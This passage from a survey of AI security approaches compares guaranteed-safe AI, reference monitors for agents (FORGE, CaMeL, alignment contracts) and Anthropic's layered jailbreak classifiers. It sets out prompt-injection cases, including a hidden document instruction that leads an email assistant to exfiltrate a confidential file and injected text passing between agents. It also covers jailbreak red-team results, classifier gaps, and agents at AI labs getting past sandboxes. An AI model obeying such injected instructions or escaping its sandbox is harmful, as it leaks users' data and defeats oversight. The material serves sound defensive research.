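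*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that a model can be true without being exact. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature is sound if the temperature stays below 50, even though it doesn't predict the temperature. For the same reason, the verifier doesn't need to know every detail of the starting conditions. Dickson does not expect anyone to measure those details for a human body or brain in the near term. The grid model above is also inexact in this way, since it sets a limit on disturbances without describing their causes.

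A model can always be made sound by allowing more possibilities, but if it allows too many, nothing useful follows from it. For example, a model in which readers might do anything after reading a chatbot's answer is sound, but under it no answer is provably safe. Anyone who narrows the possibilities has to justify doing so. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called the idea that useful sound models are feasible "risible". Another, on a second copy of the post, asked how anyone would construct a sound approximation of human psychology. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of possible human behaviours and proving safety for all of them. That could work for pedestrians, whose speed is limited, but it is much less promising for people reading advice.

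DNA synthesis shows how the difficulty of a proof depends on the claim being proved. Dalrymple and colleagues imagine an AI that verifies that the risk of harmful use of any given sequence is below a set bound. Dickson replies that this would require simulating the virus and the human body over years. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compared the demand to a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

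But Dalrymple and colleagues also propose a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. This is much easier, because the machine only has to compare each order with a list, and no one has to simulate a human body. The proof would cover only the sequences on the list. If someone designed a new pathogen, the owner would have to add it. This is a return to patching, although the machine would apply each patch without fail.

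Dickson also accuses the proponents of promising a zero failure rate. Martinez Suñe, a verification researcher who now works on the British programme, replied that the approach requires a quantifiable bound on failure, not a zero failure rate. He is right about the 2024 paper, whose guarantee includes such a bound, ε. Dickson's criticism fits Tegmark and Omohundro better, because they write about things an AI provably cannot do.

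The commenter who found sound models laughable also objected to the proponents' plans for monitoring, asking why a system with a guarantee would need it. The guarantee is conditional on the model, and a monitor can detect when the model is wrong. On the grid, a disturbance of 0.15 hertz would show that the assumed limit was too low, and the operators could switch to the backup controller. A monitor is less useful when the accident itself is the first sign that the model is wrong.

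Users also need to know whether the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. Dickson points out that the buyer of a verified DNA synthesiser cannot easily tell whether its circuits match the design or contain a secret entry point. Someone using a chatbot over the internet has no way to tell what system is running. The faulty access check in the Multics hardware is an old example of the same problem, since a proof that assumed correct hardware would have missed it. Tegmark and Omohundro propose using hardware that has its own proofs, but that hardware is also still only a proposal. Ammann lists this among the problems that the British programme has yet to solve.

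Proponents expect AI to make verification take much less effort. Dickson accepts that AI may help find proofs, but sees little sign that it will soon produce complete models of biology or collect the data they need. He argues that an AI able to do this would already be powerful enough to be the danger that verification is meant to prevent. Hatfield-Dodds adds that a developer who uses only verified software instead of a generally capable AI will not be able to compete. Neither objection rules out a low-effort check on a narrow device that engineers can already model.

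### The Safeguarded AI programme in 2026

The largest test of these ideas in this report is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public funding body. Dalrymple started it, and Ammann, another author of the 2024 paper, now directs it. Its original aim was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that approves its actions.

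Dalrymple later cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. He explained in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), that general AI models had improved faster than he expected, and that he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved £18 million from that work to its verification tools. In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

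ARIA also dropped a planned second call for projects in which software controls physical processes. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, those projects were meant to demonstrate a much less risky way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service, but rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme now mostly funds the use of AI to verify other software, which differs from guaranteeing what an AI will do.

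The strongest demonstrated result predates the guaranteed-safe AI programme. In HACMS, a project of the US defence research agency DARPA, engineers put formally verified components into real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. Ammann reports that these components, which included the small operating-system kernel seL4, withstood sustained red-teaming. Proponents of proof therefore also cite failed attacks as evidence, but here that evidence supplements a proof. HACMS showed that verified software can protect a real machine, but the software was ordinary code, not a learned model.

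The results for AI itself are much smaller. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated procedure turned what the network had learned into Python code, and his team then proved that the code adds any numbers correctly. He called it a toy example, and addition has an unusually clear specification. In the ARIA programme, a team working on pharmaceutical supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built mathematical models of their processes. It is still working with companies to build and test the AI systems that would use those models.

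The rest is planned or in progress. ARIA has committed £22 million to eight projects that will test whether AI can help prove the security of widely used software and hardware, including code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration in late 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure. In September 2026 ARIA opened another call and expects to fund a small number of projects from it. The programme is due to end in late 2027. Ammann writes that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions. She leaves open how much AI can help, because that still depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

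## The view that the security kernel belongs outside the model

A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program around it executes some of that text as commands, such as opening a file or sending an email, and returns the results to the model. Nobody knows how to verify the model, but the program around it is ordinary code. Some researchers therefore want to treat the model as untrusted software, like the user programs on a 1970s time-sharing machine, and have ordinary code check each command before it takes effect.

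This approach requires much less than guaranteed-safe AI because the checking code, or monitor, doesn't have to predict what an action will do to a power grid or a human body. It applies rules to the command itself, based on facts such as who will receive an email and where its contents came from. These rules can be almost as exact as the military's rules for handling documents.

### What coding agents lack

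Today's agents have few protections of this sort. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating systems textbooks in coding agents, which write and run software on a developer's machine. They found that only 11 had carried over with their protection intact. Another 65 were missing, and most of these were protections, such as separate privilege levels, resource limits and audit records that the audited program cannot alter. The other 40 fell in between. In some cases the function exists, but its protection depends on how the model behaves.

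Documentation doesn't always show whether code enforces a boundary or the developer has merely asked the model to respect it. Li and colleagues therefore ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, covering 25 mechanisms. Sixteen results matched their analysis, seven made it more precise, and two changed a mechanism's classification from missing to partly present. Their analysis therefore seems fairly accurate where they tested it, though they chose the mechanisms that documentation could not settle. A count of missing mechanisms also does not measure how dangerous each gap is.

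The title refers to the most privileged mode of a processor. In a coding agent, one model reads the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of downloaded files, and it cannot reliably tell them apart. By default, whatever it outputs runs with the user's full authority. Many developers respond by writing prohibitions into the system prompt. Li and colleagues conclude that such rules meet none of Anderson's three requirements for a reference monitor, because the model can ignore a rule, other text can override it, and nobody can verify that the model will follow it.

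Developers also run agents in sandboxes, which confine the whole agent to part of a computer. A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do, but the agent still has only one level of privilege inside it. In 2026, agents at AI laboratories got past sandboxes that nobody had formally verified.

### An email assistant reads a document

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a monitor that sits between an agent and its tools. Suppose a user asks an email assistant to summarise a document from an outside supplier and email her the summary, but someone has hidden an instruction in the document to forward a confidential file to an outside address.

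FORGE records each message, tool call and result as an event and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. When the assistant opens the supplier's document, FORGE records the contents as "untrusted" because they came from outside. The model follows the hidden sentence as if it were part of its task and issues a request for the confidential file. The monitor allows this because the example's policy restricts only sending. FORGE records the file's contents as "sensitive", and the model then issues a command to email them to the outside address.

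The monitor intercepts that command before any email leaves. It checks whether the recipient is external and follows the links back from the command to everything that may have influenced it. The model had both texts in its conversation when it wrote the command, so the command inherits both labels. The monitor then evaluates this rule for the action a:

Deny(a) if ExternalSend(a) and Tainted(a) and HasSecret(a)

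An event is tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on it, directly or indirectly, and the same rule applies to secrets. All three conditions are true here, so the monitor blocks the email and tells the assistant why. The assistant can still send the summary to the user, because she is not an external recipient. If it had never opened the confidential file, it could also have emailed the outside address, because the message could not have contained anything sensitive.

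This procedure does not depend on recognising the hidden sentence as an attack, so the attacker gains nothing by rewording it. That is an advantage over training a model on examples of past attacks. Palumbo and colleagues write their policies in Datalog, a database rule language in which every evaluation ends with a definite answer. In their customer-service tests, the monitor usually decided in less than a millisecond.

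They also tested something close to this example, with an agent based on the small model GPT-4.1-mini. When the agent's only safeguard was a prompt telling it not to leak data, it sent top-secret plans to the attacker in all five trials. With FORGE, it leaked nothing in five trials under each of three configurations and still completed the harmless version of the task every time. Five trials are very few, but the result doesn't depend on the model getting better at resisting the instruction.

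However, the labels are crude because they record everything that may have influenced a command, which is often much more than actually influenced it. If the user asks the assistant in the same conversation to send the confidential file to the supplier, the monitor will block the command even if she is entitled to share the file.

Palumbo and colleagues measured how such policies affect an agent's security and its ability to complete tasks. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work, which can be run with hostile instructions planted in the data the agent reads. Their agent used GPT-4o and a simple defence that repeats the user's request after each batch of tool results. With this defence, attacks succeeded in 14.1 per cent of attacked runs, and the agent completed 83.7 per cent of the tasks when nobody attacked it. They then added a strict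 policy that blocks any consequential action once the agent has read something untrusted. The attack success rate fell to 0.6 per cent, but the agent completed only 33.2 per cent of the tasks. With a finer policy, which checks whether the user requested the action and where the agent got the recipient from, 0.9 per cent of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 62.5 per cent of the tasks.

A monitor can also make an agent more useful. In simulated customer service for an airline, the average success rate of three stronger models rose from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent when FORGE enforced the airline's rules, although one of the three did slightly worse. When the monitor blocked an action, such as a cancellation that the rules did not permit, the agent received the reason and could correct its mistake.

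### Writing the plan before reading the data

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to stop the hostile command from arising at all. The first of its two models receives the user's request and a description of the tools, and writes a short program. For the email assistant, the program would open the document, have it summarised and email the summary to the user. The second model reads the document and writes the summary, but it has no tools. Ordinary code runs the program and passes values between the steps.

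The hidden instruction reaches only the second model. The instruction can't add a step that forwards a file, because the first model finished the program before anything opened the document. It can still make the second model write a false or misleading summary, so fixing the plan gives only partial protection. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains that CaMeL also tags each value with its origin and permitted readers, and can check these tags against a policy before every tool call.

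Some tasks don't fit this design. If a user tells the assistant to do whatever the supplier's checklist requires, the steps are in the untrusted document, so no program written beforehand can contain them.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent hands parts of the work to other agents. They ran five models on 949 attacked tasks each. An average of 12.9 per cent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, compared with 0.2 per cent when every agent ran CaMeL separately. For GPT-4.1, the rate fell from 36.1 to 0.5 per cent. Shumailov is also an author of this paper, so the test is not fully independent.

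All the remaining successful attacks crossed from one agent to another. An agent that had correctly treated some text as untrusted data passed it on, and the next agent received it as an instruction from its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, a team of such agents with access to untrusted data does not have the guarantee as a whole, even if every member has it. Their remedy passes data between agents through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planning model cannot see. No attack succeeded against this version.

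Zero successes in 949 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to 0.4 per cent, and this limit applies only to attacks like those in the benchmark. GPT-5.5 also had no failures without CaMeL, so the test could not show any benefit for that model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because stronger attacks that adapt to their target have succeeded against every frontier model in a large red-teaming exercise. CaMeL's design is a better argument for it than these results, as was also true of the security kernel.

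The protection also makes agents less useful. On 112 multi-step professional tasks from another benchmark, running CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, perhaps because they are better at writing a program for data they have not seen. Extending the protection across agents lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average. These figures measure only the effect of the fixed plan, because Peters-Gill and colleagues left CaMeL's data policies switched off. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that switching the policies on halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

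Garby and colleagues also identified two ways secret information could escape CaMeL's tracking, one inside the part of the system that follows the data and the other at its boundary with the surrounding code. Together with the failure between agents and its remedy, this looks rather like penetrate and patch. But that remedy, a separate data channel, differs from further training because it keeps untrusted text away from the planning model whatever the text contains. This is true only if the code works as intended, and code that nobody has proved correct can have further holes.

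Garby and colleagues therefore built a small programming language for agents, in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. They proved that secret inputs cannot affect what an outsider sees, apart from what the outsider can infer from whether the program finishes. The proof covers every program in the language that does not deliberately override a label, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. They checked it with Lean, software that verifies each step of a mathematical argument. The interpreter they verified is also the program that calls the model, so their system is closer to a verified kernel than CaMeL is. Two attacks succeeded in 1,296 attacked runs on the banking tasks, so the theorem evidently does not cover everything that the benchmark counts as a successful attack.

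### Proofs that hold whatever the model proposes

*Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) considers agents that look for security holes in a client's website. Such an agent has to attack some computers and leave all others alone, so training it to refuse every attack would defeat its purpose. An alignment contract states what the agent may do. In the paper's example, the agent may contact only the client's subdomains, use only two types of web request, both of which fetch information, make at most 10,000 requests, and report only to the operator's dashboard.

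The monitor keeps a record of the actions it has allowed. It allows a new action only if the target is in scope, the contract permits that type of action and does not separately forbid it, total usage stays within the budget, and any declared disclosure goes to an authorised recipient. If the budget is 10,000 requests, for example, the monitor allows the 10,000th and refuses the next.

Let P be any finite sequence of actions that the model might propose, and let Run(P) be the actions that the monitor lets through under a contract C. David and colleagues prove that

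Run(P) satisfies C, for every P

The proof goes one action at a time. Before any action, the record is empty and breaks no rule. If the monitor blocks the next action, the record doesn't change. If it allows the action, the action has passed every check against the record so far, so the longer record also satisfies the contract. The argument doesn't depend on why the model proposed an action, so it holds even if the model is mistaken or an attacker controls it completely.

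Lean has also checked this proof, which is easy because the monitor by definition blocks whatever the contract rules out. Making a real computer behave like the monitor in the proof is much harder. Every relevant action has to pass through the monitor before it takes effect, and the software must describe each action to the monitor correctly. If the software reports an external address as internal, the monitor will apply the correct rule to false information. Lean checks neither condition. David and colleagues leave both to whoever deploys the system, and they report no measurements of how well a working version performs.

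FORGE's guarantee has the same two conditions. Its designers connected it to several agent frameworks and to common software for making web requests, and the guarantee does not cover actions that take another route. The guarantee also depends on a complete record of influences. An unnecessary link between two events may only block something harmless, but a missing link can hide the fact that an attacker's text influenced a command. The case for the security kernel rested on similar assumptions about hardware and buildings.

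The policy must also match its owner's intent. FORGE can use a language model to translate rules from ordinary English into Datalog, but the translation may drop a condition or add one. Palumbo and colleagues say that people must validate the result before using it, since the monitor will enforce a bad rule as written.

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, models an assistant that knows the user's account number and summarises an email from an attacker. He compares it with an imaginary assistant that has the same plan and the same monitor but never obeys instructions in the data it reads. The real assistant counts as secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one could also leak. This definition avoids the need for a separate list of permitted disclosures for each task. For instance, if the user wants her availability sent to anyone who asks for a meeting, sending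 it is not a leak.

Dongol proves that an assistant meets this standard if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that a hidden instruction could use, no later than when the assistant first reads untrusted text. The theorem assumes, among other things, that each hidden instruction triggers a single tool call. If the monitor withdraws the tools after the email has arrived, the model may already have acted. But an assistant that loses its email tool cannot reply to the email it has just read. The standard doesn't measure this loss of usefulness, so a monitor that blocked everything would meet it.

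Asking the user for approval keeps the tool available, but the protection depends on exactly what she approves. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves sending a reply, and a hidden instruction uses up that approval to send private data instead. Approving the exact text prevents this, although in some circumstances the timing of the message may still reveal something. Dongol lists seven conditions that a real system must meet for his theorems to apply. One is that a fresh session clears everything the model has retained from untrusted text. Another is that the attacker cannot write to the sources the system trusts, so a calendar that accepts invitations from strangers could not be one of them.

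### Harm in the text itself

All these monitors decide where information may go and which commands may run, but not whether a paragraph is true or dangerous. David and colleagues explicitly exclude the contents of permitted messages, information hidden in the timing of actions, and the model's intentions. The email assistant's monitor can stop the confidential file from leaving, but if the supplier's document leads the model to give the wrong bank details in its summary, the user will receive them. The AgentDojo tests of FORGE showed a similar gap. The benchmark counted as successes some attempts that FORGE had blocked. Without those, the success rate under the finer policy was 0.2 per cent, and the remaining cases involved the agent's final written reply, which FORGE did not check.

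This matters much more for a chatbot. In prompt injection, the attacker and the user are different people, so labels that record where text came from can distinguish the attacker's text from the user's. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. If he persuades a model to explain how to make a pathogen, his request arrives through the trusted channel and the answer goes to the person who asked for it. The model may answer without calling a tool or reading an outside document, in which case none of the rules described above would stop it. A monitor could still prevent an agent from ordering the materials if the order went through a tool that the monitor controlled.

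The security kernel did not read documents either. It relied on the classifications that people had already given them, and nobody has classified a paragraph that a model has just written. FORGE allows a rule to call a classifier, which could label the text. The monitor would then apply the rule without fail, but its decision would only be as good as the label, and an attacker could look for wording that the classifier gets wrong.

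## The view that layered safeguards are enough if attacks become costly

Many AI developers accept that each of their safeguards will sometimes fail, but think several together can still be good enough. This approach is known as defence in depth. One layer can miss an attack as long as the next usually catches it, or the developer notices and closes the gap before the attacker has gained much.

The *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, argues for this position in detail. It focuses on people with basic scientific training who want a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic expects such a person to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a jailbreak that works for one question is of little use to him. He needs a universal jailbreak that keeps working. The report claims that the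 safeguards put "significant obstacles" in his way, but explicitly does not claim that they are 100 per cent effective.

Refusal training makes the model decline an attacker's first questions. If he finds a wording that the model accepts, classifiers check the conversation and can cut the answer off. If he gets past those too, slower and more accurate classifiers review conversations later and may alert Anthropic to the jailbreak. Contractors look for jailbreaks on public forums and black markets, and a bounty of up to $26,000 gives anyone else who finds the same jailbreak a reason to report it. Anthropic can then adjust its classifiers, often within one to ten days. Researchers with a legitimate need for blocked material can apply for an exemption, so they have less reason to look for jailbreaks.

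### From written rules to a classifier

The classifiers matter most in this scheme. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic builds them. Engineers start with a "constitution", a plain-English list of the kinds of content to allow and to block. It might allow recipes for mustard but block recipes for mustard gas. A language model without safety training writes example questions and answers of each kind. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples or recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. The engineers then train the classifiers, which are also language models, on the results and on many harmless conversations.

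The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after every token (a word or part of a word) it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless answers. In an automated test of 10,000 attacks, the classifier stopped 117 answers only after they had revealed something harmful.

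Sharma and colleagues first tried training the model itself on successful attacks, but the improvement did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example, from ordinary text to code. With classifiers, engineers can rewrite the constitution and generate new examples without changing the main model.

### The tests of 2025

For the first large test, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten prohibited questions. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. The participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417) and submitted 113 reports. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions, but none contained answers to all ten. One had seemed to, until Anthropic found that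 a software fault was releasing up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this against the classifiers, though a real attacker could still have used the fault to get the answers.

The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, making it useless as a product. Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7 per cent. In automated tests, it cut the success rate of attacks from 86 to 4.4 per cent. But the paper reports no human red-teaming of this version, so its two main results, thousands of hours of red-teaming without a universal jailbreak and a low rate of false refusals, come from different systems.

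A public challenge followed in February 2025, with eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post with the same title as the paper, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. The system held for the first five days. In the last two days, four participants got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks to be universal. Each of the four needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Their task was easier than a real attack because a grading program showed them whether an answer was good enough, and Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the challenge.

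The software developer Simon Willison objected to the all-or-nothing goal of the first test because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. An attacker could combine several such jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by pooling each participant's reports, and found that the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to at most six of the ten questions.

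### The 2026 successor

Further testing found harmful exchanges that classifiers missed when they checked only the question or only the answer. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, therefore replaced the separate question and answer classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. This needed 50 per cent more computing than the old pair, so they put a filter that needs less computing in front of it.

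The filter is a probe. While a language model writes, it computes a large set of internal numbers, and the probe takes a weighted sum of them to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. It costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed the numbers. When the probe's score is high, the system doesn't refuse at once but sends the exchange to the classifier and combines the two results:

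final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

An oversensitive probe is acceptable because a false alarm usually adds only a little computing. The probe sent on about 5.5 per cent of traffic. Anthropic says the whole system adds roughly 1 per cent to the computing required.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries for refusal. That is about a third less than the 0.073 per cent the older design refused when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt it for comparison. Anthropic reports an 87 per cent drop, using the 0.38 per cent from the 2025 paper as its baseline.

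Red-teamers, who could earn up to $35,000, spent an estimated 1,736 hours and made about 198,000 attempts. They found no universal jailbreak and one "high-risk vulnerability", meaning an attack that got answers to more than five of the eight questions, which took 30 hours to find. The rebuilt older system had 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts, nearly four times the rate. But the new system's rate is based on a single vulnerability. If the new system were no better than the old one, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12 per cent of the time. Anthropic had also changed some of the questions and the payments between the two tests. The evidence that the new system is harder to break is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it is cheaper.

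In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues describe an intermediate version with two exchange classifiers and no probe. Participants in the bounty programme made 569,000 attempts on it without finding a universal jailbreak, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. Schell would have predicted this, because the first group's failure was weak evidence of what a different group could do. Anthropic also designed, ran and graded the bounty tests of its own product, although outside bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute, attacked various versions.

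### Three layers that each miss one attack in ten

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* complains that "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts it in a chapter on security. Simple arithmetic gives a first answer. Suppose that a system has three layers and each misses 10 per cent of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share of attacks that gets past all three is

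0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or 0.1 per cent. Three mediocre safeguards would make one very good one, which is why the approach is attractive.

Suppose instead that 2 per cent of attacks defeat all three layers for a shared reason, perhaps because the developer trained the layers on similar examples, none of which resembled these attacks. Each layer still misses 10 per cent of attacks overall, but at least 2 per cent now get through all three, which is 20 times the 0.1 per cent expected if the layers were independent. (The exact figure is 2.05 per cent if the layers fail independently on the other attacks.) A fourth layer with the same weakness would leave the total at about 2 per cent, whereas a fully independent one would have cut the original 0.1 per cent to 0.01 per cent.

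Testing the layers one at a time cannot distinguish these two cases, because each layer misses 10 per cent in both. The developer has to run the same attacks against every layer and count how often all the layers miss the same attack. Even then, the result depends on the choice of attacks. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) tested safeguards for two older open models and found that one filter, at a fixed setting, blocked all 100 prompts of one type and none of 100 prompts of another. Such a filter has no single miss rate to multiply by those of the other layers, and an attacker who knows about the gap will use the second type of prompt.

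Sharma and colleagues measured what each layer contributed on a sample of prompts from their red team. A model without safeguards gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of them. Refusal training lowered this to 14 per cent, then adding an input classifier lowered it to 2 per cent, and adding an output classifier lowered it to 0.5 per cent. The output classifier therefore caught three quarters of what had got past the other layers. That is a real gain, but testing whether the layers failed independently would also require the output classifier's miss rate on the attacks that the other layers had stopped.

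Cunningham and colleagues found that, on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teaming, the probe and an external classifier agreed less about which ones were suspicious than two external classifiers did, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. This supports the advice in *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) that layers should rely on partly independent observations and models. The independence is limited, though, because the probe learned from labels produced by another of Anthropic's classifiers and may have learned that classifier's mistakes as well. Attackers may also design attacks specifically for layered systems. *STACK* (2025) developed such attacks and warns that red-teaming with a time limit could severely overestimate a layered system's security.

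### Where the layers fall short of a kernel

Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be always invoked, tamper-proof and small enough to verify. Refusal training, the classifiers and the monitoring built on classifiers are not small enough to verify, because they depend on large neural networks. The probe itself is much smaller, and would have only about 188,000 weights in an example that Cunningham and colleagues give. But it adds up numbers from inside a network with 27 billion weights, so nobody can verify what the probe's score means without understanding that network.

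Account monitoring and fast repair are also not always invoked. Monitoring reviews a conversation after the user has read the answer, and repair begins only when somebody has found a hole. The real-time classifiers do better but have gaps. Anthropic exempts vetted customers from them, and its safeguards report allows for outages during which the model might answer without them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) notes that they covered only biological weapons when they went into service in May 2025.

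The classifiers come closer to being tamper-proof. A user who can only send text can't alter or switch off a program on Anthropic's servers, although he can look for text that it misclassifies. Refusals are trained into the model's weights, so a thief who copied the weights could train the refusals away, and he would not face any of the other layers.

Of these safeguards, access limits are the most like a security kernel, because a short program can compare each account with a list of approved customers, and engineers could verify that program. But it controls only who may use a model and doesn't check whether an answer is dangerous. It will also admit anyone who has stolen an approved customer's key. Anderson's panel avoided the problem of stolen keys by assuming that the computer could reliably identify its users.

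### Cost and delay

People who hold this view can concede all of these failures, because they don't claim to have built a kernel. Their claim depends on how much effort it takes to find a universal jailbreak and how long the jailbreak then keeps working.

Only the person who finds a jailbreak has to put in the work. If that takes 50 hours of skilled work, Anthropic's largest bounty comes to $520 an hour, which may persuade many finders to report what they find. But if one of them posts a jailbreak online instead, everyone else can use it without that effort. How quickly the developer repairs it then matters more than how hard it was to find. Anthropic expects highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. This forecast assumes a good deal about attackers. For the figure to stay at one day in ten, for example, a new jailbreak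 can appear at most once every 30 days if each repair takes three days, or once every 100 days if each takes ten.

Anthropic tested fast repair on about 16,000 red-team prompts, split by date. A classifier trained on variations of the earlier half cut the success rate of the later half from 11 to 0.53 per cent. Making the new classifier took less than an hour, though evaluating and deploying it takes longer. It also blocked 21.5 per cent of legitimate questions on a biology test, up from 17.9. Since both halves came from the same red-teaming exercise, the later attacks may have been more like the earlier ones than a new attacker's would be.

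Partial success may also be worth little to an attacker. Two jailbreaks that Cunningham and colleagues examined lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74 per cent to 32 and 49 per cent. Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate how less detailed help affects a long project. In it, an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step with fully detailed help and a 50 per cent chance with half the detail. If the safeguards allow him full detail on 60 per cent of the steps and half on the rest, his average chance per step is 77 per cent, and his chance of finishing ten steps falls from about 60 per cent to about 7 per cent.

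Sharma and colleagues offer this only as an illustration, and it makes the defence look stronger than it is. It assumes the attacker gets one try at each step, but he could often notice a failure and ask again. It also assumes that success at one step is independent of success at the next, but a universal jailbreak would give him full detail at every step. Delay is also a weak defence if he can save all his questions for the one day in ten when a jailbreak is available. Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against someone who needs only a little help, but considers that threat less likely.

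In June 2026 Anthropic restated the position for a newer model. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is probably not possible for any developer at present, and that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. Anthropic aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive, and to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it could detect successful attacks and shut them down. Schell's argument refutes the claim that no holes remain, which Anthropic does not make. Anderson's panel had also estimated the cost of breaking into a system, before and after repairs, but it treated any cost, however high, as a reason to start again with a kernel, whereas the goal of the layered approach is to make the cost high enough.

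## Whether a safety policy for a language model can be stated precisely

Nobody can prove that a system is secure, or count how often it fails, without first deciding what a failure is. The designers of security kernels could define failure in one sentence. *Preliminary Notes on the Design of Secure Military Computer Systems* (Schell, Downey and Popek, 1973) required a user's clearance to be at least as high as the classification of the information he reads. Guaranteed-safe AI needs an equally exact specification, while people who rely on layered safeguards can use a looser one. The disagreement about red-teaming is therefore partly about whether anyone can write such an exact rule for a language model.

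### A rule about labels

Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, put the military rule into mathematical form. Every running program, which acts for some user, has a level from an ordered list and a set of need-to-know categories, such as project numbers. So does every file. If L stands for the level and K for the set of categories, a program p may read a file f only if

L(p) ≥ L(f), and K(p) includes everything in K(f)

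A program with secret clearance for projects A and B may read a secret file from project A, but not a secret file from project C or any top secret file. The computer only has to compare labels, regardless of what the file contains or why the user wants it. Bell and LaPadula could therefore insist on an absolute answer in every case rather than a probable one.

This rule did not stop a hostile program run by a cleared user from copying a secret file into an unclassified one, which anybody could then open. The designers later added a second rule, also a comparison of labels, under which a program that is reading one file may write to another only if the second file's level is at least as high.

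The policy stayed this simple because its designers left out the harder problems. Popek's part of the notes excludes aggregation, in which individually harmless facts together reveal a secret, and inference, in which someone deduces a secret from information they are allowed to see. It also excludes most problems that would require the computer to understand what people will do with the information. Schell considered the military's vetting of its own personnel reasonably effective, so the computer did not have to judge anyone's intentions.

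Popek added that one can prove a system correct only by showing that it meets criteria from outside its design. The armed forces already had such criteria, but the developer of a language model has to write them.

### What a monitor can enforce

Even an exact policy may be impossible to enforce by watching a system run. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), considered mechanisms, such as security kernels, reference monitors and firewalls, that observe each step of a running program and halt it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor can base its decisions only on what the program has done so far, not on what it will do next or would have done in other circumstances.

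Schneider showed that these limits put three conditions on any policy the monitor can enforce. It must be possible to judge each run without comparing it with other runs. Once a partial run has broken the policy, nothing that happens later can undo the violation. And every violation must show after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties, and each requires that some particular bad thing never happens.

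One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file. It allows everything until the program does so, then halts the program at its first attempt to send a message. Basin (2012) also includes access rules that depend on earlier events among the policies a monitor can enforce.

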